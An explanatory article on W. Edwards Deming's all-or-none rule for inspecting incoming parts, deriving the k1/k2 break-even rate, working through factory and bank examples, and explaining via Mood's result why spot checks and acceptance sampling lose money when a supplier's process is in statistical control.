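# Deming's all-or-none inspection rule: when to check everything, when to check nothing, and what AI changes

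## What is the all-or-none inspection rule, and where did it come from?

The all-or-none inspection rule is a result in industrial statistics. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every item or none. W. Edwards Deming (1900–1993) published the rule in the 1980s. He was an American statistician who had developed sampling methods for the US census, and he became famous for the lectures on quality he gave to Japanese engineers and executives from 1950 onwards. He had in mind factories that buy parts from outside suppliers, though he also applied the rule to bank transactions and payrolls. The same reasoning applies to any work that arrives in many separate pieces that someone could check, including the output of AI systems.

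Suppose a factory pays $1 to check a part. A bad part that slips through costs it $50 later, because workers must take apart a finished assembly, replace the part and test the assembly again. The break-even rate is $1 divided by $50, or 2%. If fewer than 2% of the parts are bad, the factory should check none of them, and if more than 2% are bad, it should check them all. For a delivery of 100 parts, checking everything costs $100, while checking nothing costs $50 if one part is bad and $200 if four are.

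The fullest version of the rule takes up chapter 15 of Deming's *Out of the Crisis* (1986), "Plan for Minimum Average Total Cost for Test of Incoming Materials and Final Product". Deming starts with a single kind of part and assumes that the factory tests every finished product, that a bad part always makes the product fail this test, that a good part never does, and that spare parts are available to replace the bad ones. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter for quality engineers, lists the same four conditions and calls the result the all-or-none rule, as Deming did.

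### The terms

Inspection means examining a finished item for defects. Inspection of AI work by a person is called review. The defect rate, p, is the average share of items that are defective before any inspection. The inspection cost, k1, is the cost of inspecting one item. The escape cost, k2, is the cost of letting one defective item past the inspection point. The break-even rate is k1 divided by k2. In the Spanish edition of the book, *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (1989), Deming counts as k2 only the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting an assembly inside the factory. He also concedes that repair is a small part of the loss once a bad product reaches a customer, and that nobody can estimate the business lost afterwards.

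A lot is a batch of items that a supplier delivers and a buyer judges together, such as a day's delivery of one part. In a spot check, the buyer inspects only some of the items and either leaves the rest alone or uses the result to decide what to do with them.

A process is in statistical control when its variation is stable enough to make its future defect rate predictable. Walter Shewhart, a physicist working on inspection data from the telephone manufacturer Western Electric, conceived the idea in 1924. Workers check for control with a control chart, on which they plot the results of successive small samples between limits calculated from the process's own output. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, described the state of control as a state of randomness, in which the points vary by chance between the limits, without a pattern, and the manufacturer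 can predict what the line will produce tomorrow. A point outside the limits signals a special cause, perhaps a badly set machine or an untrained worker. Deming added that factories do not start out in control but reach it by finding and removing special causes one by one.

A process in statistical control need not be a good one. In a speech in New Delhi, printed as *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), Deming showed a chart of the defects made by 20 workers doing the same operation. The process was stable at 2% defective. The workers could not lower that rate by trying harder, so management would have to change the materials, the machines or the method.

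Items are independent if, once the defect rate is known, one item's result doesn't help predict the next. If a supplier runs steadily at 1% and a buyer finds two bad parts in a sample of 50, the buyer should still expect 1% of the remaining parts to be bad. Deming applied this to lots in chapter 15, and most of the case against spot checks depends on his claim that when a process is in statistical control, a sample from a lot gives no information about the rest of that lot. He put the word "incredible" in brackets after it, evidently expecting resistance.

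### The practice the rule was aimed at

By the time Deming wrote the chapter, the textbook answer to how much to inspect was acceptance sampling, in which the buyer inspects a sample from a lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. Inspecting every item is expensive, and it is impossible when the test destroys the item, as with ammunition. Western Electric's handbook chapter *Inspection Procedures* presented inspecting every unit and making a decision on the lot as two ways to assure that the shop had done its job and to keep defective product from being shipped.

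The method matured at Western Electric. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, Harold Dodge joined the company shortly after Shewhart, wondered how many samples an inspector needed to take from a lot, and began to work out tables. He and Harry Romig had developed a set by 1927 and published it in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1941.

A simple sampling plan has a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector draws n items at random from the lot, and the buyer accepts the lot if c or fewer are defective and otherwise rejects it. With n = 50, c = 1 and lots much larger than the sample, the buyer accepts about 91% of lots when 1% of the supplier's items are bad, 74% when 2% are bad, 28% at 5% and 3% at 10%. Statisticians call the curve through these points the plan's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would drop straight from certain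 acceptance to certain rejection at the chosen quality level, but the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that a buyer gets that curve only by inspecting the entire lot. Any plan with a smaller sample accepts some bad lots and rejects some good ones.

Dodge and Romig drew up their tables for rectifying inspection, in which the buyer checks every item of a rejected lot and replaces the bad ones. Under the plan above, if the screening catches every defect, a supply that is 1% bad comes out about 0.9% bad on average, and one that is 3% bad comes out about 1.7% bad. That is roughly as high as the outgoing figure can go, because the buyer rejects and cleans more of the lots when the supply is worse. At 10% bad, the buyer screens nearly every lot in full, and the outgoing share falls to about 0.3%. The maximum, here 1.7%, is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). The buyer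 can choose a limit, look up a plan that meets it, and rely on the long-run average staying within it without knowing anything about the supplier.

The US armed forces introduced sampling to many more people. Picatinny Arsenal used sampling techniques as early as 1934, and in 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of standard tables for Army Ordnance, which the services taught in intensive courses. The tables were based on an acceptable quality level, or AQL, a percentage of defects at which the buyer would accept the great majority of lots. If a supplier's quality was worse than the AQL, the scheme tightened inspection, so the supplier got more lots back and had to bear the cost. After the war the tables grew into the standard MIL-STD-105, which went through versions A to E. Under version D, two rejections among five consecutive lots triggered the tightened plan, which usually had the same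 sample size and a smaller acceptance number. Five acceptances in a row brought back the normal plan.

Neither the Dodge–Romig tables nor MIL-STD-105D started from the cost of a defect. As Deming read them, Dodge and Romig minimised the cost of inspection for a quality level that was already fixed. He found it hard to see any purpose in MIL-STD-105D except to penalise a supplier financially when quality slipped. Since the standard made no use of cost figures, he thought nobody should be surprised if it led to a plan that cost twice as much as full inspection. He also wrote that a company that buys to an average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) of 3% is telling its supplier that it is in the market for 97 good items and three bad ones in every hundred, and that because the limit is only an average, some of the company's customers will receive a good deal more than their share of the bad ones.

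That criticism is fair only if the buyer knows k1, k2 and p. A wartime purchasing office dealing with new suppliers may have known none of them, which would have made a table that needed only the lot size and a target attractive. Cost models before Deming's already included a break-even rate, but their users then looked up a matching sampling plan in the tables of MIL-STD-105A. Deming dropped the sampling plan and acted on the break-even rate directly.

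### How Deming changed his mind

Deming came out of the tradition he attacked. In his acknowledgments, he names Dodge and Shewhart among the men he had been privileged to work under as an apprentice. During World War II he helped develop a course in statistical quality control, first given at Stanford in 1942 to people from the war industries and the armed services' procurement agencies.

Deming was still recommending the standard method in March 1971. His New Delhi speech lists 24 uses of statistics in a company, and the fourth is a set of rules for sampling and accepting a stream of lots, one lot at a time, to guarantee an average outgoing quality limit "after Dodge and Romig". He argued that a supplier could not predict the cost of making a product without knowing how the buyer would sample it. He called the acceptance plan "as necessary for economic production as the specification" of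 the item itself.

Deming's tone had cooled by August 1975, when he complained in the journal *Interfaces* that nearly all textbooks on quality control taught only the detection of special causes and acceptance sampling. He still granted that both were important, but said that sampling served to dispose of product already on hand and that "acceptance sampling does not build quality that is not already there". His complaint was about priorities, so a manager could agree with it and still use the sampling tables for incoming parts.

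Deming made the objection about cost in the book he published in 1982 as *Quality, Productivity, and Competitive Position* and again in 1986 as *Out of the Crisis*. He argued that any sampling plan a buyer adopts to reduce the average share of defects will only raise the average total cost above the minimum. He regretted that the standard plans took up so much space in textbooks, including his own books on sampling. Lot size is one of the two figures a user needs to find a plan in MIL-STD-105D, but in a memorandum to a company that made coated rods and received the unfinished rods in lots of 2,800, Deming wrote that the lot size was irrelevant.

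Most of the later argument was in place by 1971. Deming's New Delhi speech recommended lot-by-lot sampling, and its next item urged buyers to help suppliers bring their processes into statistical control. These recommendations conflict, because once a supplier has reached statistical control, the sample no longer helps to tell a good lot from a bad one. Deming accepted that consequence in the 1986 chapter, but he still recommended a sampling rule for supplies in what he called a state of chaos, where quality swings unpredictably.

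### The third point for management

Deming was better known for his 14 points for management than for any formula, and the third is compatible with a rule that sometimes prescribes inspecting everything. A course handout by Cherry, *Quality (Part 11)*, reprints two versions of the point that the Toronto *Globe and Mail* ran after Deming's death in December 1993. In the newspaper's summary, companies should stop spending money on inspecting products as they come off the assembly line and spend it on improving the process. That reads as a ban, but Deming's more detailed wording does not. It is to cease dependence on inspection and "eliminate the need for inspection on a mass basis" by building quality in from the start. A company that still needs mass inspection has not yet met the third point, and until it does, it has to decide what to do with the parts it has bought.

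Deming objected to relying on inspection because it comes too late, when the item's quality, good or bad, is already there. He quoted Dodge as saying that nobody can inspect quality into a product. Routine inspection is also unreliable because inspectors get bored and tired, and adding more of them can make it worse. Deming described a printing firm that had every proof read 11 times and was still plagued by errors and complaints, since each reader relied on the other ten. But in the same pages he allowed exceptions. He thought mistakes were inevitable but intolerable in making complex integrated circuits and in the paperwork of banks and insurance companies, so the only solution was to sort the good from the bad. He also noted that minimizing total cost may require 100% inspection of some items, and referred the reader to chapter 15. *Four Days with Dr. Deming*, a book on his management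 teaching, likewise puts its rules for inspection, and a heading on when to use mass inspection, under the third point.

The all-or-none rule and the third point fit together because the rule gives the cheapest way to handle parts at the current defect rate, while the third point is about lowering that rate. In the example with $1 and $50, a factory whose supplier runs at 4% defects should inspect everything and pay $1 a part. If the supplier gets down to 1%, the factory should stop inspecting, and its cost falls to 50 cents a part. At 0.1%, it is 5 cents. Deming said a buyer and a single supplier should work together to lower the rate, first until no inspection is needed and eventually towards zero defects.

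This matters more for products with many parts, because the chance that at least one part is bad grows with their number. Deming's example was a car boot with 70 welded seams. One failure in 2,100 welds was excellent by the standards he described, but it still meant that about one boot in 30 would leak. No manufacturer can afford to inspect every part of a complicated product, so the uninspected parts have to be almost free of defects.

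In New Delhi, Deming had warned against treating any optimum as final. When an optimum is unwelcome, he said, "we may be smart to use some dynamite and alter the conditions." A calculation for one company had put the best workload at 60 items per inspector per day, which would have required more inspectors than the company could easily find or house. The statistician suggested better controls for supervision and some physical changes instead, and after a trial period the best workload had tripled.

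A company that doesn't inspect parts to sort them can still examine some to learn about the process. Deming approved of taking small samples for control charts, which he called professional work. He also wanted buyers to look over incoming material, perhaps skipping some lots, and compare what they found with the supplier's charts. SPC for Excel likewise cautions that a buyer who has stopped inspecting must still check often enough to know that the supplier's process remains in statistical control.

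## How is the break-even between full inspection and none worked out?

The example with the $1 check and the $50 repair left out the cost of finding a good part to replace each bad one. Finding one takes more inspection, whether the bad part turns up on the inspection bench or in a finished assembly. Deming included this cost in his proof in chapter 15 of *Out of the Crisis*. It cancels because it is the same with full inspection or none, so the break-even rate is exactly k1 divided by k2.

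### The assumptions

The proof uses the four conditions set out earlier: a single kind of part, a final test of every product, a test that fails if and only if the part is bad, and a stock of spares. Deming defined a bad part as one that makes the product fail the final test. If inspectors reject a part that would have caused no trouble later, he wrote, the company has not yet defined what it means by a defective part and should examine its test method. The supplier charges for the spares, but Deming treated their price as overhead and left it out of the proof, because the company pays it under either policy.

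The model also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad part, an assumption that a later section drops, and that the test leaves the part intact. Testing ammunition, for example, destroys it. Some defects, such as poor chrome plating, are so expensive to detect on arrival that the customer discovers them months later. For both destructive tests and defects that are expensive to detect, Deming's answer was to improve the process that makes the part.

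### The cost of one part

A factory picks one part at random from a delivery in which a share p is bad. It can inspect the part or send it straight to the production line.

The cost of a replacement comes first, since both policies need it. A worker takes a spare from the stock and inspects it, which costs k1. The spare may also be bad, with probability p, and then the worker has to start again with another. The average cost of finding a good part, k, is therefore the cost of one inspection plus p times the same average cost again:

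k = k1 + p·k, so k = k1/(1 − p)

If the factory inspects the part, it pays k1 for the inspection and, with probability p, the cost of a replacement:

cost with inspection = k1 + p·k1/(1 − p)

If the factory doesn't inspect the part, it pays nothing unless the part is bad. In that case the product fails its final test, and the factory pays k2 to take it apart, repair it and test it again, plus the cost of a replacement:

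cost without inspection = p·(k2 + k1/(1 − p))

The replacement term is the same in both lines, because a bad part needs replacing wherever it turns up. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

difference = k1 − p·k2

Inspection costs more than it saves if this difference is positive, and less if it is negative. The difference is zero when p = k1/k2.

For a lot of 1,000 parts, with k1 at $1 and k2 at $50, the average costs are as follows.

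| Defect rate | Bad parts in the lot | Inspect all | Inspect none | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $1,010.10 | $510.10 | None, by $500 |
| 2% | 20 | $1,020.41 | $1,020.41 | No difference |
| 4% | 40 | $1,041.67 | $2,041.67 | All, by $1,000 |

If 4% of the parts are bad, inspecting the whole lot costs the factory $1,000, plus $41.67 to find good spares for the 40 bad parts. If it inspects nothing, 40 assemblies fail and cost $2,000 to repair, and finding good spares still costs $41.67.

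Needless inspection wastes k1 − p·k2 per part, which can never be more than k1. Skipping inspection when it was needed wastes p·k2 − k1 per part, which approaches k2 − k1 if nearly every part is bad. In this example those limits are $1 and $49 a part, so a manager who knows nothing about the defect rate has some reason to lean towards inspecting everything.

The calculation has also become a classroom game. Burke, Davis and Kaminsky published an article called "The (k1, k2) Game" in the magazine *Quality Progress* in 1993, and SPC for Excel explains how to play it with a deck of cards. A player deals 15 cards as the incoming delivery, and every club counts as a defect, so p is 25%. One group has an inspection cost of $1 and an escape cost of $10, which puts the break-even rate at 10%. This group should inspect everything, at an average cost of about $20 a hand, compared with about $42 without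 inspection. A second group has costs of $2 and $5. Its break-even rate is 40%, so it should inspect nothing and pay about $29 a hand instead of $40. The rule gives the lowest average cost over many hands or deliveries, but not the lowest cost on every hand. About one hand in 20 contains no more than one club, and on such a hand the first group would have saved money by skipping inspection.

### Three of Deming's examples

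A television manufacturer was testing every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. When Deming asked how many bad ones the tests found, the engineer in charge checked the figures for recent weeks and said one or two in 10,000. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, or 100 times as much as the first test, so the break-even defect rate was 1%, far above the actual rate of about 0.015%. By testing, the company was losing 29.6 cents on every circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them, which was nearly 10% of the cost of making the set. The engineer had explained that the supplier lacked the equipment for such strict tests, but Deming thought the supplier was doing very well without it, given how few circuits were bad.

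A car maker's case was close to break-even. The company tested each engine for $20 before fitting it into the powertrain, and repairing one that failed cost $40. An engine that failed later, as part of the powertrain, cost $1,000. Deming split the $1,000 into the same $40 repair and an extra $960, so k2 was $960 and the break-even failure rate was one in 48, or about 2.1%. One in every 1,000 engines that passed the first test failed later, but the company paid for those whether or not it tested every engine, so they did not affect the choice.

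Deming wrote that if 2% of the engines failed the first test, the company should keep testing them all and try to improve quality until it could stop testing. By his formula, dropping the test would have been 80 cents cheaper per engine. He didn't comment on this, but elsewhere in the chapter he says that near the break-even rate the choice hardly matters, and that he would inspect everything there to gather information as fast as possible. If a late failure cost only $500 on top of the repair, the break-even rate would be 4%, and at a 2% failure rate the company would save $10 an engine by dropping the test.

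The bank example came from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company in New York. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents, and correcting an error at a later stage cost $500 on average, so the break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. The department could not get its error rate below about one in 1,000, which was twice the break-even rate. Even at this low rate, checking 1,000 transactions cost $250 and prevented an average of at least $500 in corrections.

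The formula changes slightly if the company can't repair the finished product and has to scrap it or sell it at a lower grade. An uninspected part then costs p·k2 on average, without a replacement, while an inspected part still costs k1/(1 − p). The break-even rate is then the value of p at which p·(1 − p) equals k1/k2. Deming applied this version to the coated rods mentioned earlier. Inspecting a rod cost 7 cents, a failed finished product cost $15, and about 1% of the rods were bad. Full inspection cost 7.07 cents a rod and no inspection cost 15 cents, a difference of nearly $1,600 a week on 20,000 rods. The correction for scrapping raised the break-even rate only from 0.467% to 0.471%. When few parts are bad, 1 − p is so close to 1 that k1/k2 can be used for both versions.

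### Lots on both sides of the line

So far p has been a single known number, but the defect rate varies from lot to lot. In the two simplest cases, this variation doesn't change the decision. In Case 1, even the worst lot the company expects to receive has a defect rate below the break-even rate, so the company should inspect nothing. In Case 2, even the best lot it expects has a rate above break-even, so it should inspect everything. Deming wrote that inspecting nothing is not a rule to follow in ignorance, and he insisted that the forecast of lot quality rest on past performance, preferably on control charts that buyer and supplier keep together.

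Often some lots fall on one side and some on the other. If the supplier's process is in statistical control, Deming's advice is the same as before. The buyer compares the long-run average with k1/k2 and treats every lot alike, even though some lots will happen to be on the wrong side. (The next section explains why the buyer can't do better by sampling to pick those lots out.)

Deming extended the rule to processes somewhat out of control. If only a small share of lots falls on the wrong side of the break-even point, and none of them very far, the company can follow the policy that suits most lots and come close to the lowest cost. If the defect rate is drifting upwards, the control chart shows the drift, so the company can switch to full inspection before the average crosses the break-even point.

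A company with two suppliers can apply the rule to each one separately if the plant keeps their parts apart, which Deming admitted is hard in practice. If the parts arrive thoroughly mixed in a constant proportion and both suppliers are reasonably stable, the company can treat the mixture as a single supply. But Deming thought a thorough mixture of two suppliers' parts was the worst situation a plant manager could have, and he advised buying from one supplier.

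The hardest case is the state of chaos, which arises when a single supplier's quality is erratic or when the plant uses material from very different sources with no fixed pattern. The lots arrive without labels giving their defect rates, so the company can't apply the rule lot by lot. While it tries to get out of this state, it can inspect everything, which at least has a predictable cost of k1/(1 − p) per part.

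The alternative that Deming recommended came from Joyce Orsini, who worked it out in her 1982 doctoral dissertation at New York University. Her rules depend only on how many times larger the escape cost is than the inspection cost:

- If k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, inspect every part in every lot.
- If k2 is at least 10 times but less than 1,000 times k1, test a sample of 200 parts from each lot. If the sample contains no bad part, accept the rest of the lot. If it contains one, inspect the rest.
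- If k2 is less than 10 times k1, inspect nothing.

Under Orsini's rules, a company inspects everything if the break-even rate is 0.1% or lower, nothing if it is above 10%, and samples in between. Deming said that the rules bring the average cost well below that of full inspection, but he gave no figures. Suppose, for example, that half of a factory's lots of 1,000 parts are 0.1% bad and the other half are 10% bad, in no predictable order, and that k1 and k2 are still $1 and $50. Replacement costs are left out because they are the same under every policy. Inspecting nothing then costs an average of $2,525 a lot, and inspecting everything costs $1,000. Under Orsini's rules the average is about $690, because sampling catches practically all the bad lots and lets 82% of the good ones through without full inspection. If the lots were labeled good or bad, the factory could inspect only the bad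 ones, and the average would fall to $525.

The rules are crude in the middle band, because the sample size stays at 200 whether k2 is 20 or 900 times k1. When k2 is 50 times k1, it is cheapest to use a lot that is 1% bad without inspecting it, but a sample of 200 will contain at least one bad part 87% of the time and send the lot to full inspection. So for most ratios in this band, a factory that follows the rules will inspect more than it should. That is the less expensive of the two mistakes, and Deming valued the rules mainly for being easy to follow. He also described a plan by the statistician Francis Anscombe that comes close to the lowest cost under almost any circumstances, but considered it a little difficult to apply. He counted the trouble of using a rule as part of its cost, particularly the errors people make when a plan needs a statistician's attention.

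Deming suggested keeping a running chart of Orsini's samples, with several samples combined into each point so that it represents three or four bad parts on average. The chart may show that the supply is steadier than the company had thought, in which case the company can go back to one of the two simple policies. Deming saw a drawback in any plan that bases the inspection of a lot on a sample, because the amount of work varies from day to day. A production manager who runs short of parts may take them from the lot whether or not anyone has inspected them.

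### Products with several parts

A real product has many parts, each with its own defect rate and inspection cost. For a product with M parts, Deming let k_i be the cost of inspecting part i, p_i its defect rate, and K the cost of a failed assembly, which he assumed to be the same whichever part caused the failure. If all the defect rates are small, the chance that an assembly fails is close to the sum of the defect rates of its uninspected parts. For example, if two uninspected parts are each defective 5% of the time, the sum is 10% and the exact chance is 9.75%.

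The total cost is a sum with one term per part, which is k_i if the part is inspected and K·p_i if it is not. The company should therefore inspect exactly those parts for which K·p_i is larger than k_i. The earlier rule applies to each part separately, with a break-even rate of k_i/K.

Suppose that a failed assembly costs $50 and that the product has three parts. Part A is bad 4% of the time and costs $1 to inspect, part B is bad 0.1% of the time and costs 20 cents, and part C is bad 1% of the time and costs $2. Leaving a part uninspected costs an average of $2 for A, 5 cents for B and 50 cents for C, so only A is worth inspecting. Inspection and failures together then cost an average of $1.55 per product, compared with $3.20 for inspecting all three parts and $2.55 for inspecting none.

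Many good decisions about single parts can add up to an expensive product. Take a radio with 300 parts, each bad once in 1,000 times and each costing 10 cents to inspect, with the same $50 for a failed assembly. Inspecting any one part costs 10 cents and saves an average of 5, so the factory should inspect none of them. Yet 26% of the radios will fail their final test, at an average cost of about $13 for every radio made. Inspecting all 300 parts would cost $30. If the suppliers cut the defect rate to one in 10,000, the average cost of failures would fall to about $1.50, a bigger saving than any choice between inspecting and not inspecting could produce.

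Deming pointed out that K rises as products become more complex. When an assembly with hundreds of parts fails, someone has to find out which part caused it, the first diagnosis is often wrong, and two parts may have failed at once. A higher K lowers every part's break-even rate, so parts that didn't need inspection before may now need it.

One remedy is to build and test the product in sections. Deming estimated that the cost of a defect rises perhaps tenfold with each stage of production. If the factory tests a subassembly before building it into something larger, k2 for the parts inside is only the cost of fixing the subassembly. The factory can then apply the rule again at the next stage, treating the subassembly as the part. Some subassemblies will need no inspection, and others strict inspection of every unit.

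### What happened in factories

The main test of the rule on factory data came in 1985, when Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, analysed several manufacturing examples. Practice at the time in these examples agreed with Deming's criterion, and full inspection had saved money or avoided costs where the criterion called for it. Papadakis made it a critical condition that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch from a period out of control reaches the inspection station. He also noted that Deming's equations for incoming parts and for work passing between two steps of a process become the same when few items are bad.

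This is evidence that engineers can apply the rule to real production and save money by doing so. It is weaker evidence that the rule beats other policies, because Papadakis analysed particular cases and did not compare factories that followed the rule with factories that didn't. He was also not a complete outsider, as Deming thanks him in chapter 15 for his comments on inspection with cheap screening tests.

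Deming meant full inspection to last only until the process had improved enough to do without it. But in several of Papadakis's cases the process still hadn't improved enough after a long time, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely.

Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, thought the rule reasonable for a company that had the figures for the formula, but found that companies seldom do. To know p, a company has to inspect a fairly large number of parts before it can decide whether to inspect, and it has to repeat this from time to time because the defect rate may change. The two costs draw on data from several departments, and including slightly different items in them can completely change the result. Puntel expected an analyst without good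 information to overestimate k2, which would make full inspection the usual practice.

If the true escape cost is $50 and the analyst puts down $150 to be safe, the break-even rate drops from 2% to 0.67%. A factory with 1% bad parts will then inspect everything and pay $1 a part, when inspecting nothing would have cost an average of 50 cents a part. Puntel concluded that without a good value for p and proper cost estimates, the rule was not a workable policy, especially for incoming material.

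Puntel's objection is strongest when the defect rate is close to the break-even rate, but a mistake costs least there. The television maker could have been wrong about p or k2 by a factor of 10 and would still have been right to stop testing circuits. Estimating p becomes a serious problem when escapes are very expensive and defects are very rare. For a part that is bad once in 5,000 times, Deming calculated that a company would have to inspect 80,000 parts to find about 16 bad ones, and the estimate would still have a standard error of 25%. The process might also have changed between the first part and the last. For defect rates of a few per million or per billion, he thought that p could not be estimated by inspecting finished parts, however many were inspected. The manufacturer has to measure parts during production, perhaps four in a row 25 times a day, and plot the measurements on control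 charts.

Some suppliers now work at that level. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) reported that some makers of car parts can deliver a million units in a row without a defect. He called Deming's formula "simple and logically unimpeachable" but agreed with Deming that damage to a company's reputation is hard to quantify.

His example is a factory that receives 1,000 units of a component every day and has found three bad ones in the first million. At that rate, inspecting every unit for $1 would cost $333,000 for each bad one found, so inspection would be justified only if each escape cost more than that. A repair on the assembly line costs far less, but a failure that might kill someone could cost more.

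Baudin then asked whether the factory could gain anything by inspecting part of each delivery. His Bayesian calculation first assumed that every defect rate was equally likely, then updated that assumption with the three bad units in a million. Without inspection, a delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no bad units, so a bad one gets through about once in 249 days. Inspecting 260 of the 1,000 units lengthens the interval to 332 days, and inspecting 510 lengthens it to 499. Reaching 999 days would require checking 760 units a day, and the factory might have stopped using the part by then.

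Baudin preferred to build simple gauges and mistake-proofing devices into the production line. They may be less thorough than an inspection on arrival, but they check every part without adding labour or delaying material. He also thought that a single bad part from a supplier this good is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed. The buyer should then report the problem to the supplier and inspect every incoming unit until it is confident that the supplier is performing as well as before.

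## Why does a spot check lose when the defect rate is steady and known?

A spot check can save a buyer money in two ways. The inspector catches the bad parts in the sample before they do any damage, and the buyer may learn something from the sample about the uninspected parts. But if the buyer already knows the defect rate and the parts are independent, the sample adds no information about the uninspected ones. The only benefit left is catching the bad parts in the sample, which is worth the same for every part inspected. So if inspecting one part saves more than it costs, inspecting all of them does too.

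### Inspecting a fixed share

Suppose that a factory inspects a share f of its parts, picked at random, and sends the rest straight to the production line. Each inspected part costs k1, and each uninspected part costs an average of p·k2. The cost of finding good replacements is the same for any share, so it can stay out of the sum. The average cost per part is then

average cost = f·k1 + (1 − f)·p·k2 = p·k2 + f·(k1 − p·k2)

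This is a straight line when plotted against f, running from p·k2, the cost of inspecting nothing, to k1, the cost of inspecting everything. If the line slopes, its lowest point is at one of its ends. It is flat only if p equals the break-even rate, and then every share costs the same. With k1 at $1 and k2 at $50, as before, the average costs per part are as follows.

| Share inspected | 1% bad | 2% bad | 4% bad |
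|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 10% | $0.55 | $1.00 | $1.90 |
| 50% | $0.75 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| All | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

When 1% of the parts are bad, each inspection costs $1 and saves an average of 50 cents, so every inspection loses 50 cents on average. When 4% are bad, each inspection saves an average of $2, so every one gains $1. Checking only some of the parts could be cheapest only if the early inspections were worth more than the later ones. That could happen if inspectors could pick out the most suspicious parts first, but here the parts all look alike.

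A manager who doesn't know the defect rate might check half the parts as a hedge. This costs 25 cents a part more than the best policy if the rate is 1%, and 50 cents more if it is 4%. Wrongly checking everything at 1% costs 50 cents more than the best policy, and wrongly checking nothing at 4% costs $1 more. A manager who knows the rate can choose the best policy and doesn't need a hedge. Checking about a tenth of the parts is more common but is a poor hedge, because at a 4% defect rate the factory still pays 90% of the avoidable cost.

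### Letting the sample decide about the rest

Acceptance sampling goes further than inspecting a fixed share, because the sample result determines what happens to the whole lot. With a steady supply, this could save money only if the uninspected items in lots that fail had a higher defect rate than those in lots that pass.

In the plan described earlier, the buyer inspects 50 parts, accepts the lot if no more than one is bad, and otherwise inspects the rest. Suppose each lot has 1,000 parts. If 1% of the supply is bad, the buyer accepts 91% of the lots and inspects an average of 135 parts per lot, at a cost of about $567 a lot, compared with $500 for no inspection. If 4% is bad, the buyer accepts only 40% of the lots and inspects an average of 620 parts, at a cost of about $1,380, compared with $1,000 for full inspection. The plan does lead to more inspection when the supply is worse, but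 in both cases it costs more than the cheaper of full inspection and no inspection. It costs the same as inspecting that average number of parts chosen at random, because the sample doesn't help predict how many of the remaining parts are bad. When 1% of the supply is bad, the 950 parts outside the sample contain an average of 9.5 bad ones, whether the lot is accepted or rejected.

The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* has a smaller example. A buyer receives lots of 50 parts from a supply that is 4% bad, inspects five parts from each lot and rejects the lot if any of the five is bad. The buyer rejects 18.5% of the lots, and the accepted lots are still 3.6% bad. They are better than the supply only because the five inspected parts are all good. The other 45 are 4% bad on average, which makes 1.8 bad parts in 50, or 3.6%. The rejected lots are about 3.7% bad once the bad parts found in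 the samples are removed, so the buyer has sent back nearly a fifth of the lots even though they are practically the same as the accepted ones. The example assumes either that the supplier's process is in statistical control or that someone mixed the product well before dividing it into lots.

The same textbook describes an old industrial practice of inspecting a fixed percentage of every lot, often rejecting the lot if the sample contains a single bad part. With a 10% sample, a lot that is 4% bad passes 81% of the time if it contains 50 parts, 42% of the time if it contains 200 and less than 2% of the time if it contains 1,000. If the buyer inspects the rest of every rejected lot, they end up inspecting about 27% of the parts in the 50-part lots and nearly all of those in the 1,000-part lots. The amount of inspection therefore depends on lot size, which may reflect how many parts fit on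 a pallet and has no bearing on whether inspecting a part saves money.

### Mood's result

The statistician Alexander Mood worked out the theory behind these examples in 1943, in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*. If a process makes bad parts independently and at a constant rate, the number of bad parts in a lot follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Mood showed that the number of bad parts in a random sample from such a lot is uncorrelated with the number in the rest of the lot. The two numbers are in fact independent, so even a very bad sample is no reason to expect the rest to be bad.

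It is as if each part had its own coin toss when the machine made it, and picking 50 parts afterwards has no effect on how the other 950 tosses came out. Barnett (1991) gave a longer proof in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*. It starts with the chance of finding r bad parts in a sample from a lot that contains a known number of them, then averages over all the numbers the lot might contain. The lot size drops out, leaving the chance of finding r bad parts in a sample taken directly from the process. A lot is itself a sample from the process, so a manufacturer who only wants to monitor the defect rate gains nothing by sampling from lots instead of directly from the process.

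Barnett was replying to Allison and Ude, who had concluded in the magazine *Quality Australia* that if Mood was right, a sample contains no information about the lot. Barnett called this fallacious, because the lot includes the sample. If N is the lot size, n the sample size, p the supply's defect rate and r the number of bad parts found, the expected number of bad parts in the whole lot is (N − n)·p + r. For a lot of 1,000 from a supply that is 1% bad, a sample of 50 with no bad parts gives an expected total of 9.5, and a sample with three gives 12.5. The extra three are the bad parts already found, and the expected number in the other 950 is 9.5 either way.

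Barnett also considered the case where the buyer replaces the bad parts in the sample with tested good ones, as in Deming's model. The only bad parts left in the lot are then in the remainder, and the sample result no longer helps predict how many there are. Barnett concluded that when the process is in control, it is unsound to use the sample to decide whether to inspect the remainder, and that Mood had claimed no more than that.

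This is also why a buyer can't use sampling to find the lots whose defect rate happens to be above break-even. If a steady supply is 1% bad and arrives in lots of 50, about 9% of the lots contain two or more bad parts, a rate of at least 4%, and inspecting one of those lots in full would save money. But when a sample of five turns up a bad part, the inspector removes it, and the other 45 parts contain an average of 0.45 bad ones, the same as after a clean sample. Leaving those 45 alone costs an average of $22.50, and inspecting them costs $45.

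People understandably find this hard to believe, because Mood's result applies only while the defect rate stays the same. Suppose a supplier's known defect rate is 1% and an inspector finds five bad parts in a sample of 50. Most people would want to inspect the rest of that lot, and they would probably be right. A steady 1% process produces a sample that bad only about once in 7,000 tries, so it is more likely that the rate has changed.

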